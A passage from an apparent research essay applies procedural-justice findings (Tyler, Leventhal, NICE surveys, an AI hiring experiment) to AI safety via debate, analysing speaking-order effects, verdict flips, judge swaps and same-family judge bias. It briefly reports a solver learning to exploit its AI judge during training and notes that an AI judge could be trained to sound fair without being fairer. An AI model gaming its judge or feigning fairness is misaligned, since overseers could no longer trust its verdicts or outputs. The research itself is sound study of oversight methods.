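Tyler's main explanation is that people lacked the information to judge consistency. Someone who called the police about a noisy neighbour cannot easily compare the result with a friend's escape from a speeding ticket. But they can tell from a single meeting whether an officer was polite, seemed honest and made an effort. Tyler contrasts his respondents with prisoners Jonathan Casper interviewed in the 1970s. The prisoners knew a lot about what the police and courts usually did, and they judged their own sentences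 against it.

The weights also changed with the situation. People who had been to court gave more weight to decision quality (.26 against .14), correctability (.25 against .10) and lack of bias (.13 against .02) than people who had dealt with the police. In disputes between two parties, representation had the largest weight, and effort to be fair dropped to .07, compared with .30 where there was no dispute. Consistency had a weight of .12 in disputes and .03 elsewhere, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 18% of the cases involved a dispute, which may partly explain why consistency had such a low weight overall.

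Winners and losers also weighed the rules differently. Ethicality had a weight of .39 among people with a good outcome but only .15 among those with a bad one. Losers cared more about whether the official had tried to be fair, and they gave some weight to consistency (.09). They did not pay more attention to bias and dishonesty, although Tyler had predicted that they would.

Across six such differences in situation, 16 of 48 comparisons were significant, far more than chance would produce. For differences between people, such as age, race, income and politics, only 5 of 64 comparisons were significant, about as many as expected by chance. Tyler concluded that no procedure is fair in every situation, but that Americans largely agree on what makes a procedure fair in a given situation.

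### What the questions measured

Some of Tyler's questions match Leventhal's rules poorly. Leventhal's ethicality rule could cover deception, spying or threats, but Tyler measured it as politeness and concern for rights, and counted the question about lying under honesty. Concern for rights correlated more strongly with fairness (.67) than politeness did (.58). Ethicality's weight of .21 is good evidence that people want respectful treatment, but much weaker evidence about how they would react to a polite procedure that used deception.

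Someone who thinks a procedure was fair will probably also think the judge tried to be fair, so the weight for effort to be fair, the largest in the table, may partly come from asking nearly the same question twice. Tyler also groups effort and honesty with lack of bias under impartiality, so the weight of .07 for bias reflects only what it adds beyond the other two. That weight may also be low because only 11% of people reported any bias.

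Tyler's consistency scale may not have measured consistency. People said whether their treatment was better than, worse than or the same as some standard. If their answers were scored from worse to better, a person treated better than everyone else would score high, even though that treatment is inconsistent. Tyler seems to have scored the answers this way, because the treatment half of the scale correlates .59 with politeness, and he uses the same comparisons elsewhere in the article to measure how favourable people's experiences were. If so, the weight of .04 reflects how much doing better than others mattered, and it hardly tests Leventhal's rule.

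The correctability question was whether people knew where to complain, and a third did. But the answer depends as much on the citizen's knowledge as on the procedure, and a complaints agency may never reverse a decision.

The published numbers for correctability also do not fit together. In a regression of this kind, a feature's correlation with the fairness rating has to equal its own weight plus a contribution from each of the other features:

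r_c = β_c + Σ β_k r_ck,

where r_c is correctability's correlation with fairness, β_c is its weight, β_k is the weight of another feature k, and r_ck is the correlation between correctability and that feature. Tyler gives β_c as .14, and the correlations r_ck as small positive numbers between .02 and .10. The other features then add about .08, so r_c should be about .22. The table in the article has .04.

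Rounding cannot produce a gap that large. The gap is even larger for decision quality, which has a printed correlation of .37 when the other figures imply about .7. For the remaining six features, the implied correlations are within .08 of the printed ones. Correctability's correlations with the other features may have lost their minus signs in printing. With minus signs, the formula would give about .06, which is close to the printed figure. Negative correlations would also make sense if people learned where to complain because officials had treated them badly. But this is a guess, and it would not explain the gap for decision quality. The weight of .14 is too unreliable to show whether correctability matters more than consistency.

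### Why two measures of importance can disagree

Even with perfect questions, a regression weight and a person's stated priorities can differ, because a standardised weight depends on how much a feature varies among the people surveyed. It equals

β = b × s_x / s_y,

where b is how far the fairness rating moves for each point on the feature, s_x is the standard deviation of the feature, and s_y is the standard deviation of the fairness ratings. Suppose that people in two towns care equally about consistency, so that b is 0.5 in both, and that s_y is 1 in both. In the first town officials are erratic and s_x is 1, so the weight is .50. In the second, nearly everyone gets the same treatment and s_x is 0.1, so the weight is .05. People in the second town would be just as angry about inconsistent officials, but they have hardly met any. In Chicago, 68% of respondents thought that their treatment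 was similar to what others received.

Overlap between features is another cause. If honest officials are usually also polite, the regression splits the effect between honesty and politeness, and chance variation in the data can determine which gets the larger weight. People may also name the principles they think ought to matter, while their ratings depend on what they happened to see.

A worked example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose a city can reform its parking-fine office in one of two ways. Reform A trains clerks to treat similar cases alike, which raises consistency by one standard deviation and changes nothing else. Reform B lets an independent officer cancel wrong fines, which raises correctability by one standard deviation and changes nothing else. With Tyler's weights, the gain in perceived fairness is

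- reform A: 1 × .04 = 0.04 standard deviations
- reform B: 1 × .14 = 0.14 standard deviations.

Reform B is three and a half times as good as reform A. But the early studies point to reform A because they rank consistency first. They rank the rules without measuring their importance on a common scale. Suppose someone divides 100 points of importance among the rules, giving 30 to consistency and 10 to correctability. With these points as weights, reform A gains 0.30 and reform B gains 0.10, which makes A three times as good.

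Both answers could be right, depending on what people can see. A driver who sees only their own fine will not notice that the clerks have become more consistent, but may well notice a new right to have the fine cancelled. If a newspaper reports that the old office fined some drivers and excused others for the same offence, readers can see the inconsistency, and their stated priorities become a better guide to their reactions.

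### Rationing health care

NICE is a public body that advises Britain's National Health Service on which treatments to provide. *Procedural justice in public healthcare resource allocation* (Tsuchiya, Miguel and colleagues, 2005) asked 80-odd members of the public what mattered in how NICE makes decisions. Respondents ranked six characteristics of the process, compared them in pairs, and said whether each was valuable for its own sake, for leading to better decisions, or for both reasons.

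Accuracy came first, followed by consistency, impartiality, reversibility and transparency. The sixth characteristic was voice, meaning involving the public or patients, perhaps through representatives. Its rank changed with the format of the question, so the survey doesn't show whether people rank it high or low. For each characteristic, about a quarter to a third of respondents valued it entirely for its own sake.

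The list is close to Leventhal's but has transparency where he has ethicality. The questionnaire defined each term. Accuracy meant the quality of the information behind a decision, as it did for Leventhal, and reversibility meant that people could dispute a decision and get it changed if there was a reason to. This definition describes correctability much better than knowing where to complain does. Reversibility still ranked below consistency, which supports the early studies against Tyler, although eighty people is a small sample and a ranking does not show how big the gaps are.

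Dolan, Edlin and colleagues (2007), in *It ain't what you do, it's the way that you do it*, also took health-care rationing as their example. They used qualitative and quantitative methods to compare six characteristics of a fair procedure, and asked whether people value them for their consequences. Standard welfare economics evaluates an action only by its consequences, so it leaves out something people care about if they value a fair procedure for its own sake.

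The ranking may depend on who is deciding what. *The nature of procedural preferences for health-care rationing decisions* reports a survey of the general public on six dimensions of procedure. The importance of all six varied with the level at which the decision was made, so a ranking for a national body like NICE may not hold for a decision closer to the patient.

### The rules as a package

Most research on fairness at work does not separate the six rules. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001), a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 183 studies from 1975 to 1999. It treated Leventhal's rules as a single block and compared it with Thibaut and Walker's process control, the chance to present one's case.

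Leventhal's rules as a group correlated .53 with perceived procedural fairness, or .68 after a correction for imprecise questionnaires. Process control correlated .41 with it, or .51 corrected. When Colquitt and colleagues entered process control into a regression first, it explained 26% of the variance in fairness perceptions. Leventhal's rules then explained another 21%, and respectful treatment and good explanations together added 6%.

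Entering process control first makes it look more important than it is, because any variance the predictors share is attributed to the one entered first. If Leventhal's rules were entered first, they would explain about 46% of the variance (.68 squared), and process control would add only about one percentage point, probably partly because representativeness already includes having a say. The rules also keep much of their weight (.30) when the regression controls for how fair people think the outcome was, while the weight of process control drops to .03.

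This is strong evidence that Leventhal's list captures much of what people mean by a fair procedure. But it can't resolve the argument over consistency, because a company could get the same total score by doing moderately well on all six rules or by doing very well on three and badly on the other three.

The rules may also not all belong together. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, surveyed 341 chief executives of small Australian organisations about the government's regulation of their business. Consistency, correctability, control, impartiality and ethicality correlated closely enough to form one measure, but accuracy did not fit. In Tyler's data the exception was correctability, which was nearly unrelated to everything else. The executives' sense of control was the only facet with a significant link to changes in their organisations' compliance,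 so the things that make a procedure seem fair may not make people comply with it.

### An experiment on AI hiring

Surveys like Tyler's cannot separate the effect of one feature from everything that usually comes with it. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, avoided this problem with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between descriptions whose features vary at random. They had each of 1,919 US job seekers compare eight pairs of systems for screening job applications and pick, from each pair, the one they would rather have evaluate them.

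The systems differed in six ways. An AI decided alone, screened applicants for a human who chose among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. The system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. Each system also had or lacked four other features: an explanation, the option of a human evaluation from the start, a human review after rejection, and an independent audit for bias.

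| Change to the system | Rise in the probability that people choose it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens and a human then decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Human review after rejection | 15.6 |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
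| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Correctability was clearly important in this experiment. Human review, which represented it, raised the chance of being chosen by more than twice as much as the bias audit did. The features varied at random, so good systems also having good appeals cannot explain the result. No feature represented consistency, representativeness or ethicality, so the experiment does not settle the dispute over consistency.

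The size of an effect also depends on the range the experimenters chose. Cutting wrongful rejections by 20 percentage points mattered almost twice as much as adding a review. Cutting them by one point would have mattered less than a tenth as much as the review, because each point was worth about 1.4. Whether accuracy matters more than appeals therefore depends on how much accuracy and what kind of appeal are being compared. Wang and colleagues warn against using the effects as rates at which people would trade one feature for another.

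The main question was why people value an appeal. If they value it because it corrects errors, they should value it more when the system makes more of them. Suppose a review reverses half of the system's wrongful rejections. It then helps 5 out of every 100 qualified applicants when the error rate is 10%, and 15 when it is 30%, so people should value it much more at the higher rate. But the effect of the review differed by only 0.1 percentage points between the two error rates, with a 90% confidence interval from −2.0 to 2.2. People did notice the error rate. It strongly affected their choices, and 92% correctly answered a question about whether it had varied.

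This supports, but does not prove, the view that people value a right of appeal partly as a sign of their standing, like the students in MacCoun's account whose comments came too late to matter. The description said only that a review was available, so respondents may have assumed that a company with a bad screening system would also run bad reviews. They may also have taken the offer as a sign that the system was better than its error rate suggested. Respondents were also choosing between imaginary systems, and didn't have to spend the time and effort that a real review takes.

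Human involvement did not matter more to people when the error rate was higher, either. It was worth 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. The drop at 30% disappears under another standard statistical model, so it may not be a real effect.

On a five-point scale, respondents averaged 2.85 when asked whether an employer has the right to use AI in hiring, but 3.24 when asked whether they would apply to one that does. About 8% doubted that the practice was legitimate but intended to apply anyway. Someone who needs a job may have little choice, so a steady flow of applications does not show that applicants accept the procedure.

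### Those who decide and those who live with the decision

The studies above mostly asked people who were, or imagined themselves to be, on the receiving end of a decision. Sivasubramaniam and Heuer, in *Decision Makers and Decision Recipients*, review several quantitative studies of whether judges and other decision makers see fairness differently from recipients. Decision makers care more about efficiency and reaching the right outcome, and procedural fairness affects them less than it affects recipients.

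Sivasubramaniam and Heuer use the group-value model to explain what recipients want. In this model, people take a trustworthy authority, a neutral procedure and respect for their rights as signs that the group values them. Decision makers need these signs less because their place in the group is already secure. A judge might reasonably be proud of clearing a long list of cases with few mistakes, yet leave a litigant feeling insulted by a four-minute hearing.

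Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) tested related ideas in several countries. In one study, students in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong recalled a conflict and how people had dealt with it. In another, American and Japanese students rated ways of resolving an imaginary dispute. Trust in the other person's good intentions was more closely related to perceived fairness when a third party handled the conflict than when the two sides dealt with it directly. This fits Tyler's finding that effort to be fair mattered most. Respect for a person's status mattered more to the Americans than to the Japanese, so his conclusion that different kinds of people judge procedures alike may not hold outside the United States.

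### What carries over to AI debate

Nobody appears to have measured how people weigh the six rules in AI debate. The research on job seekers comes closest, but the systems in it involved no opposing arguments, and a hiring decision, unlike most debate verdicts, is about one particular person.

The safest conclusion for AI debate is that accuracy alone will not be enough. Every study here found that people care about several things, and the job seekers wanted a review even from the most accurate system offered. Showing that a debate usually reaches the right answer meets the standard that developers are likely to care about most, but patients who have to live with advice on kidneys may apply other standards.

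Which rules matter most to people probably depends on how they encounter a debate's verdict. Someone who reads that a hospital used a debate to help set its transplant policy is in much the same position as the people Tsuchiya and colleagues asked about NICE, and will probably want good information and equal treatment first. A patient who has just moved down the list because of that policy has a dispute and a bad outcome. Tyler's results suggest that this patient will care more about being able to state their case and about whether anyone was trying to be fair.

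The finding about effort to be fair is the hardest to transfer to AI debate. Litigants can form an opinion about a human judge's intentions by watching the judge, but it is unclear what people would look for in an AI judge. They might judge the developer's motives instead, or want a human somewhere in the process, as the job seekers did. A developer could also train an AI judge to sound warm and conscientious, which might make its verdicts seem fairer without improving them.

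Tyler's low weight for consistency should not be applied to AI debate. If his explanation is right, people ignored consistency because they could not see it. In AI debate, anyone with access to the system can run the same question twenty times and publish the results. A patient who learns that the advice came out one way in eleven runs and the other way in nine has the kind of information that Casper's prisoners had, and will probably use it to judge whether the procedure was fair.

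The weights also don't show which rules make a debate reliable. Bias had a small weight in Chicago, where few people noticed any. An AI judge that favours whichever debater speaks first could distort thousands of verdicts, and nobody reading a single transcript would notice. A developer who spent money only on problems the public noticed would leave that bias in place.

A conjoint experiment could measure the missing weights. Respondents would choose between debate designs that differ in how often a rerun gives the same verdict, who picks the judge, what evidence the judge can check, whether patients contribute a statement, whether a human reviews complaints, and whether a debater may argue for an answer it thinks false. The range for each feature would have to be realistic, because consistency will look more important if the share of reruns that give the same verdict varies from 50% to 100%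 than if it varies from 90% to 95%. Patients, doctors and developers should answer separately. For a question without an answer key, the experimenters could not include an error rate. They could say how often the judge agreed with a panel of ethicists or with a survey of the public, but respondents who distrust ethicists might count agreement with them against the design.

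## Consistency: assignment of sides, speaking order and stable verdicts

Leventhal's consistency rule gives three tests for AI debate. *Equal sides* means neither answer starts with an advantage unrelated to its merits. *Like verdicts* means similar questions get similar verdicts, so two hospitals with the same shortage of kidneys do not receive opposite advice. *Stable rules* means the design of the debate stays the same from year to year unless someone openly changes it.

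A debate design can treat both sides equally and still fail to produce stable verdicts, or the reverse. A judge that always sides with the first speaker is stable over time but unfair to the second speaker. Deciding by coin toss gives both sides the same chance, but the same question can get a different verdict when it is debated again.

### Equal treatment and identical treatment

Suppose each side in the transplant debate may write 50 words. The debater who supports ranking patients by expected years of life can make its case in a sentence. The debater who opposes it needs more room to explain why the ranking disadvantages the poor twice. The limit therefore hurts only the opponent, and allowing that side 100 words might be closer to equal treatment.

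Unequal rules like this are hard to get right because the designer needs to know how large the imbalance is. In Go, two equally strong players should each win about half their games, so the designer can work out from a lopsided record how many points the second player needs. In a debate, one answer may be better, so a side that wins 70% of the time is not necessarily getting favourable treatment.

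With an answer key, the designer can compare how often a side wins with how often it is right. If 70% of a solver's solutions are correct and the judge accepts only 40%, the critic has too much of an advantage. By that standard, Kenton and colleagues (2026) had good reason to limit the critic's words but not the solver's solution, since unrestricted critics won almost every debate. In a debate on transplant policy, nobody knows how often either side ought to win, so the designer cannot tell from the win rate alone whether extra words for one side correct an imbalance or create one.

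### Who argues for which answer

Random assignment gives every debater the same chance of getting the easier answer. This matters a lot when the debaters are different models, but hardly at all when they are copies of one model. In Carro and colleagues' simultaneous debates (2025), OpenAI's o3 beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 80% of the time, although each model argued for both answers equally often. In a single debate between these two, the answer assigned to o3 would probably win. Random assignment still treats the two answers equally on average, because each is equally likely to go to o3. It does less to keep verdicts consistent, because two hospitals with the same question could get opposite advice if the stronger debater were assigned a different answer each time.

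Having two models debate each question twice, swapping answers in between, removes the luck of being assigned the easier answer. Carro and colleagues did this with all six pairs of their four models, and the judge read every debate in two orders. That makes four verdicts per pair and 24 per question. If an easy answer wins all four of a pair's verdicts, each model gets two wins.

A developer more interested in the question than in the models can count the same four verdicts by answer. If one answer wins all four, that suggests the result does not depend on which model argued for it or which spoke first, while a two-two split suggests that it does. This method passes the test of equal sides and exposes failures of like verdicts, but it requires twice as many debates and four times as many verdicts. It also doesn't help when both debaters are copies of one model, because swapping their answers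 only repeats the debate. If the model argues better for the answer it believes, as the models in this study did, that answer has the advantage in every debate.

Letting a debater choose its side can make the choice depend on the judge. Before each sequential debate, Carro and colleagues described the judge to the debater as someone whose outlook conflicted with the debater's own earlier answer. The models then often switched to the answer that such a judge would prefer, but rarely did so without a description. The same model may therefore take different sides of the same question before different judges. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 open debates avoided this problem because the model answered the question alone, with no judge to please.

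Letting models choose their sides is also an unreliable way to balance the assignment. Carro and colleagues ran each sequential debate twice, with a different model choosing its answer each time. The models switched sides between runs if they chose the same answer, but kept the same sides if they chose different ones.

Solvers and critics have different jobs, so this design does not try to treat them identically. Kenton and colleagues trained one model in both roles, using about half of each training batch for each role, so no debater was permanently the critic. The answers are still treated unequally, because only the solver's answer is judged and the critic never has to offer a better one. This is reasonable for a mathematics problem, where a correct solution has no real flaw to find. Every solution also faces the same kind of attack, which helps similar solutions get similar verdicts.

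Every way of ranking transplant patients has serious drawbacks, so a good critic may defeat whichever one the solver proposes. The developer can check this by holding another debate in which the solver proposes ranking by waiting time. If the critic wins both debates, its wins are poor evidence against either policy.

### Who speaks first

In a sequential debate with three speeches each, the second speaker can reply to all three of the opponent's speeches, but the first speaker can reply to only two. Carro and colleagues tested whether this matters by having each of their six pairs hold 290 sequential debates before an AI judge. If order made no difference, the second speaker should win about 145 debates per pair, but in five of the six pairs it won far more, too many to be due to chance.

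Speaking second may be only part of the explanation. The first speaker was always the debater that had chosen its side, often to suit the outlook of the judge in the description. The real judge had no such outlook because it was instructed to stay objective. Many first speakers may therefore have left their opponent the answer that the real judge found more convincing.

*Debatrix* (2024) gives an older and more extreme example. GPT-4 judged 66 four-team debates and chose the team that spoke last 56 times, but never either of the two teams that opened the debate. In the reference results, the last team won only about ten debates. *Debatrix* suggests that the last speaker seems more convincing because it can refute the others without being refuted.

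Human judges, by contrast, have favoured the side that spoke first. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, analysed the verdicts of 369 people who each read an AI debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates where neither side used the manipulative techniques being tested, the figures were 75% and 32%.

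But Liu and colleagues used only four stories, and the speaking order within each story never changed. The debater accusing the culprit went first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories in which it went second may simply have been harder. Using hundreds of judges does not solve this, because they all read the same few stories.

The two experiments used different judges, questions and formats, so both results could be right. A designer cannot assume that the second speaker always has the advantage. Giving the first speaker extra words would reduce the bias Carro and colleagues found but increase the bias Liu and colleagues found.

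The effect of speaking first may fade during a long exchange. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic AI agent debated abortion, climate change and gun violence in all six possible orders. In the early rounds, all three expressed more right-leaning attitudes when the Republican spoke first and more left-leaning ones when the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, their attitudes were about the same whoever had started. But the study measured the debaters' attitudes, and a judge who reads the transcript in order sees the early rounds first.

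Reversing the speaking order of a sequential debate means holding the debate again, so the arguments change too. *When Order Matters* (2026) compares mirrored debates, which have the same models, questions and rules but the opposite speaking order. If the verdict changes, the cause could be either the new arguments or the order in which the judge read the speeches.

Swapping the order of simultaneous speeches avoids this ambiguity. Carro and colleagues used only simultaneous debates in their 2026 study, partly because of their earlier result, and produced 200 transcripts from 100 pairs of opposing claims. The drawback is that debaters have to wait until the next round to answer a point. Both final speeches also go unanswered, but this affects both sides equally.

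### What averaging both orders removes

Suppose an answer would win with probability p if order had no effect. Coming first adds d to its chances, and coming second subtracts d. The average over both orders is

[(p + d) + (p − d)] / 2 = p,

so d drops out, whatever its size and whichever position it favours. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, if the stories were equally hard, p + d = 0.63 and p − d = 0.41. That gives p = 0.52 and d = 0.11. Without any order effect, the judges would have been barely better than a coin toss at finding the culprit.

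The formula holds only if coming first helps an answer as much as coming second hurts it. If coming first adds 0.15 and coming second subtracts 0.05, the average is p + 0.05, so a bias of 0.05 remains.

Averaging also does not settle every case, because p is a probability and a debate needs a verdict. The verdict is clear when the judge picks the same answer in both orders, but if it picks whichever answer comes first, each answer wins once and the debate is tied.

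### How often verdicts flip

Recent measurements of how often this happens come from AI judging in general, where a model picks the better of two finished answers, rather than from debates. AI judges have the same weakness in debates, though. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that some judges chose answer A over answer B even after the arguments had swapped places.

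*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight AI judges on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers was reversed. The weakest judge, a small Qwen3 model, changed 32%. More accurate judges changed fewer verdicts, but all eight changed some.

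If this 14.7% rate also applied to debates, about 15 of every 100 verdicts would change when the order was swapped. A developer who has the judge read each debate only once cannot tell which ones. Having the judge read each debate in both orders would identify them, but those debates would still be undecided.

The flip rate also does not show how large d is. A verdict flips when the judge picks the first position both times or the second position both times, and these cases can cancel out:

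| Cases in which the judge picks the first position twice | Cases in which it picks the second position twice | Wins for the first position in 200 readings | Advantage of coming first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 85 + 30 = 115 | 7.5 percentage points |
| 8 | 7 | 85 + 16 = 101 | 0.5 percentage points |

In both rows, 15 verdicts depend on the order. A developer who checked only whether the first position wins more than half the time would see almost no problem in the lower row, because that check only tests whether the two positions have an equal chance of winning. The flip rate tests whether the verdict stays the same when the order changes.

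Average accuracy can also hide verdicts that flip when the speaking order is swapped. When a verdict flips, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so using both orders gives the same average accuracy as picking one at random. This may be why Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that using both orders made little difference to the judge's accuracy.

Newer models may change their verdicts less often when the order changes. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) subtracted the verdict changes that occur when a judge sees the same prompt again. After that subtraction, order changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five language models from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two older ones. These figures are not directly comparable with the 14.7%, which comes from trickier comparisons and was calculated without that subtraction.

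Lukassen and colleagues also tested typed decision models, a cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each answer without an explanation. Changing the order flipped up to 24% of their verdicts, even though the prompt told them to ignore it. Averaging the probabilities from both orders can help to settle flips. If a judge gives an answer a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the verdict flips, but the average of 0.65 still favours that answer. Averaging doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. Most of the verdicts that flipped were close. Across most of the biases the study tested, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those above 0.9.

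If a judge gives only verdicts and its verdict changes when the speaking order is swapped, the right way to handle the case depends on how the verdict will be used. In training, each side can receive half the reward, which favours neither. A hospital needs advice, but declaring a tie at least shows staff that the debate did not settle the question, so a person can look at it. Picking one order at random would treat both sides equally, but patients should know if the advice depended on the order.

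Wording, like order, is an irrelevant difference between similar cases. Before their 2025 debates, Carro and colleagues asked four models for their views on 300 questions, then asked again with the questions paraphrased. They discarded every question on which at least one model changed its view, which left 145. Swapping the order cannot detect sensitivity to wording, so a developer also needs to run the debate with the question paraphrased.

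### When the judge model changes

Replacing the judge can change results even when the arguments stay the same. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five AI judges compare 4,000 pairs of chatbot responses, each in both orders, and recorded a tie when the two orders gave conflicting verdicts. Depending on the judge, the two orders agreed for 78.5% to 89.4% of the pairs. Han and Kim then used each judge's verdicts to rank the nine AI systems that had written the responses, and compared the result with a ranking from human votes. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is

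τ = 1 − 2D/36,

where D is the number of pairs of systems, out of 36, that the two rankings put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The judge with the lowest score disagreed with the human ranking on 15 pairs, and the two with the highest score disagreed on only 2. The human votes record people's preferences, so the low score does not prove that the judge was wrong. But it does show that the choice of judge can largely determine which system looks best.

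In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) found a smaller effect in an AI-refereed game. In each of 378 actions, a player stated its odds of success, an adjudicator turned them into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the outcome. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed, so any changed outcome came from the adjudicator. Switching the adjudicator between Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed more outcomes than rerunning the same one, by about 3 percentage points, but nine games were too few to confirm the difference. Many disagreements between the adjudicators probably left the outcome unchanged, because a new target number matters only if the roll falls between it and the old one.

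Developers can meet the requirement for stable rules for a while by freezing the judge, as Kenton and colleagues did in their 2026 study, but the debaters keep changing. In the study's comparison runs without a critic, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 during training and became more superficial as the solver learned to exploit the judge. Solutions late in training got a much less careful reading than earlier ones, even though the rules and the judge were the same. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

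A developer that wants to switch to a better judge could first run the new judge on a set of old debates and publish every verdict that changes. Totals alone can hide these changes, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. When Epstein replaced the game's rulebook with four AI judges, 40 outcomes changed, 24 in one direction and 16 in the other, so the number of successes changed by only 8.

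### Consistently wrong

A judge can be consistently wrong. If a question has a right answer and the verdict flips when the speaking order is reversed, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, but two matching verdicts may both be wrong. If 15 of 100 cases flip and the judge reads each case once, with the speaking order chosen at random, it should make about 7.5 mistakes on those 15 cases. Its expected accuracy is therefore at most 92.5%, and it could be much lower because many of the other 85 verdicts may also be wrong.

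A judge that repeats its verdicts may still change them when the order is reversed. In Han and Kim's study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave the same result every time they repeated a comparison in both orders, but the two orders disagreed on about 14% of the pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most consistent across orders, but its ranking of the systems was further from the human ranking than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's was.

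High consistency can also be a sign that the judge pays little attention to the debate. Carro and colleagues (2025) found that their judge chose the same answer in about 85% of its verdicts on a question, even though the debaters varied, and took this as evidence that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part in its decisions. A judge that ignored the arguments and always voted for its prior belief would be even more consistent.

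### Fixed rules and particular cases

A developer could make transplant verdicts very consistent by telling the judge always to prefer the policy that saves the most years of life. But one group of patients may have poor survival figures because hospitals used to treat them badly. As with magistrates and sentencing, the judge needs some freedom to take this into account, and that freedom makes its verdicts somewhat less consistent.

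Military wargames have had the same problem for two centuries. In the 1820s, umpires decided the result of each move with tables and dice, but by the 1870s many relied on their own judgement because the tables were too slow. Epstein compared versions of both methods in the AI-refereed game. When the judge started from the rulebook's target number and could adjust it, running it again changed 3% to 6% of outcomes. When the judge set the number itself, 14% to 16% changed. Some reduction was inevitable because a shared starting point pulls the numbers together. Epstein warns that "Stable is not the same as right", and the experiment did not measure which rulings were correct.

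The case was identical both times, so a judge with a good reason to depart from the rule should have found that reason again. The extra changes in verdict without a rulebook are therefore not a sign that the judge paid closer attention to each case. A developer can tell attention from noise by rerunning the debate with and without the fact behind the departure, as with the patients' statement. If the judge may depart from a rule only when it gives a reason, it keeps some freedom and the developer knows which fact to remove in the rerun.

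## Bias suppression: how judges are chosen and combined

A judge can treat every debate the same way and still favour one kind of answer. Leventhal traced bias to self-interest and attachment to preconceptions. In the transplant debate, a surgeon whose hospital publishes its survival rates has an interest in ranking patients by expected years of life. A retired magistrate has no such interest but may have decided long ago that young patients should come first.

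A judge that is misled by style fails on accuracy rather than bias suppression. A developer can distinguish the two failures by having the debaters exchange styles. A judge that believes the more fluent debater would change sides, whereas a biased judge would stay with the same answer. The developer can replace a biased judge or add others to outvote it, but a judge that falls for fluent writing needs better evidence, and its replacement may need it just as much.

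Self-interest and preconceptions are harder to tell apart. Kunda (1990) describes an old objection that people in studies of motivated reasoning may reach self-serving conclusions simply because their existing beliefs make those conclusions seem plausible. After a career in a hospital that measures success by survival, the surgeon may sincerely think that ranking by expected years is fair. If so, the surgeon would give the same verdict even if the hospital stopped publishing its survival rates.

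### What self-interest could mean for an AI judge

An AI judge doesn't work for a hospital or earn a salary, but its developer may have a stake in the debate's outcome. For example, a company that sells AI advice to hospitals would be a poor choice to supply the judge for a debate about whether hospitals should take advice from AI at all.

A judge may also be related to a debater. Developers release models in families whose members share much of their design and training data, and a judge might prefer its own family's writing. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested for this preference in four families of openly available models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No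 judge scored its own text, because a different model wrote its family's answers. An answer got 1 point for a win, 0 for a loss, and 0.5 for a tie or for a verdict that changed with the order.

The obvious way to look for favouritism is to compare how a judge scores its own family with how it scores the others. By that measure, the Qwen judge looks very biased, because it gave Qwen's answers 0.620 on average and the other families' 0.460. The Yi judge looks impartial, at 0.497 and 0.501. But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and compared the judges:

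lift = (score from the related judge) − (average score from the three unrelated judges).

The unrelated judges gave Qwen's answers 0.544 and Yi's 0.421, so both families gained 7.6 percentage points from having a judge from their own family. Gemma gained 8.4 points and Llama 3.4, and the average over all four was 6.7. The average may be an underestimate, because more than half the verdicts changed with the order of the answers, and counting those as ties hides any preference in them.

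Better answers do not seem to explain the family effect. On comparisons where two human annotators agreed about the winner, the effect was as large as before after accounting for their opinion. Familiarity explains more of it. The judges could predict text from their own family more easily, giving each token (a word or piece of a word) about twice the probability on average. Once Awuni and colleagues allowed for predictability, the family effect shrank by 61%. They do not claim that predictability is the cause, but the result fits the objection that Kunda describes. A judge may favour a model from its own family without recognising it, simply because that model's text seems natural.

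These results come from judging single answers rather than debates, and all four model families date from 2024. If the average lift carried over to debates, a judge from the same family as one debater would side with that debater about 57% of the time in debates that would split unrelated judges evenly. This matters when the debaters come from different families. If both are copies of one model, the preference should roughly cancel because the judge is related to both.

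Shared training data can still bias the judge in that case. If every model in the family has learned the same falsehood, the debater arguing for the truth has to persuade a judge that starts with the same error. This preconception favours the false answer whichever debater argues for it.

### Judges who start out wrong

Researchers can study preconceptions directly by asking judges what they think before the debate. Carro and colleagues did this in a 2026 study with 507 people and eight AI models as judges.

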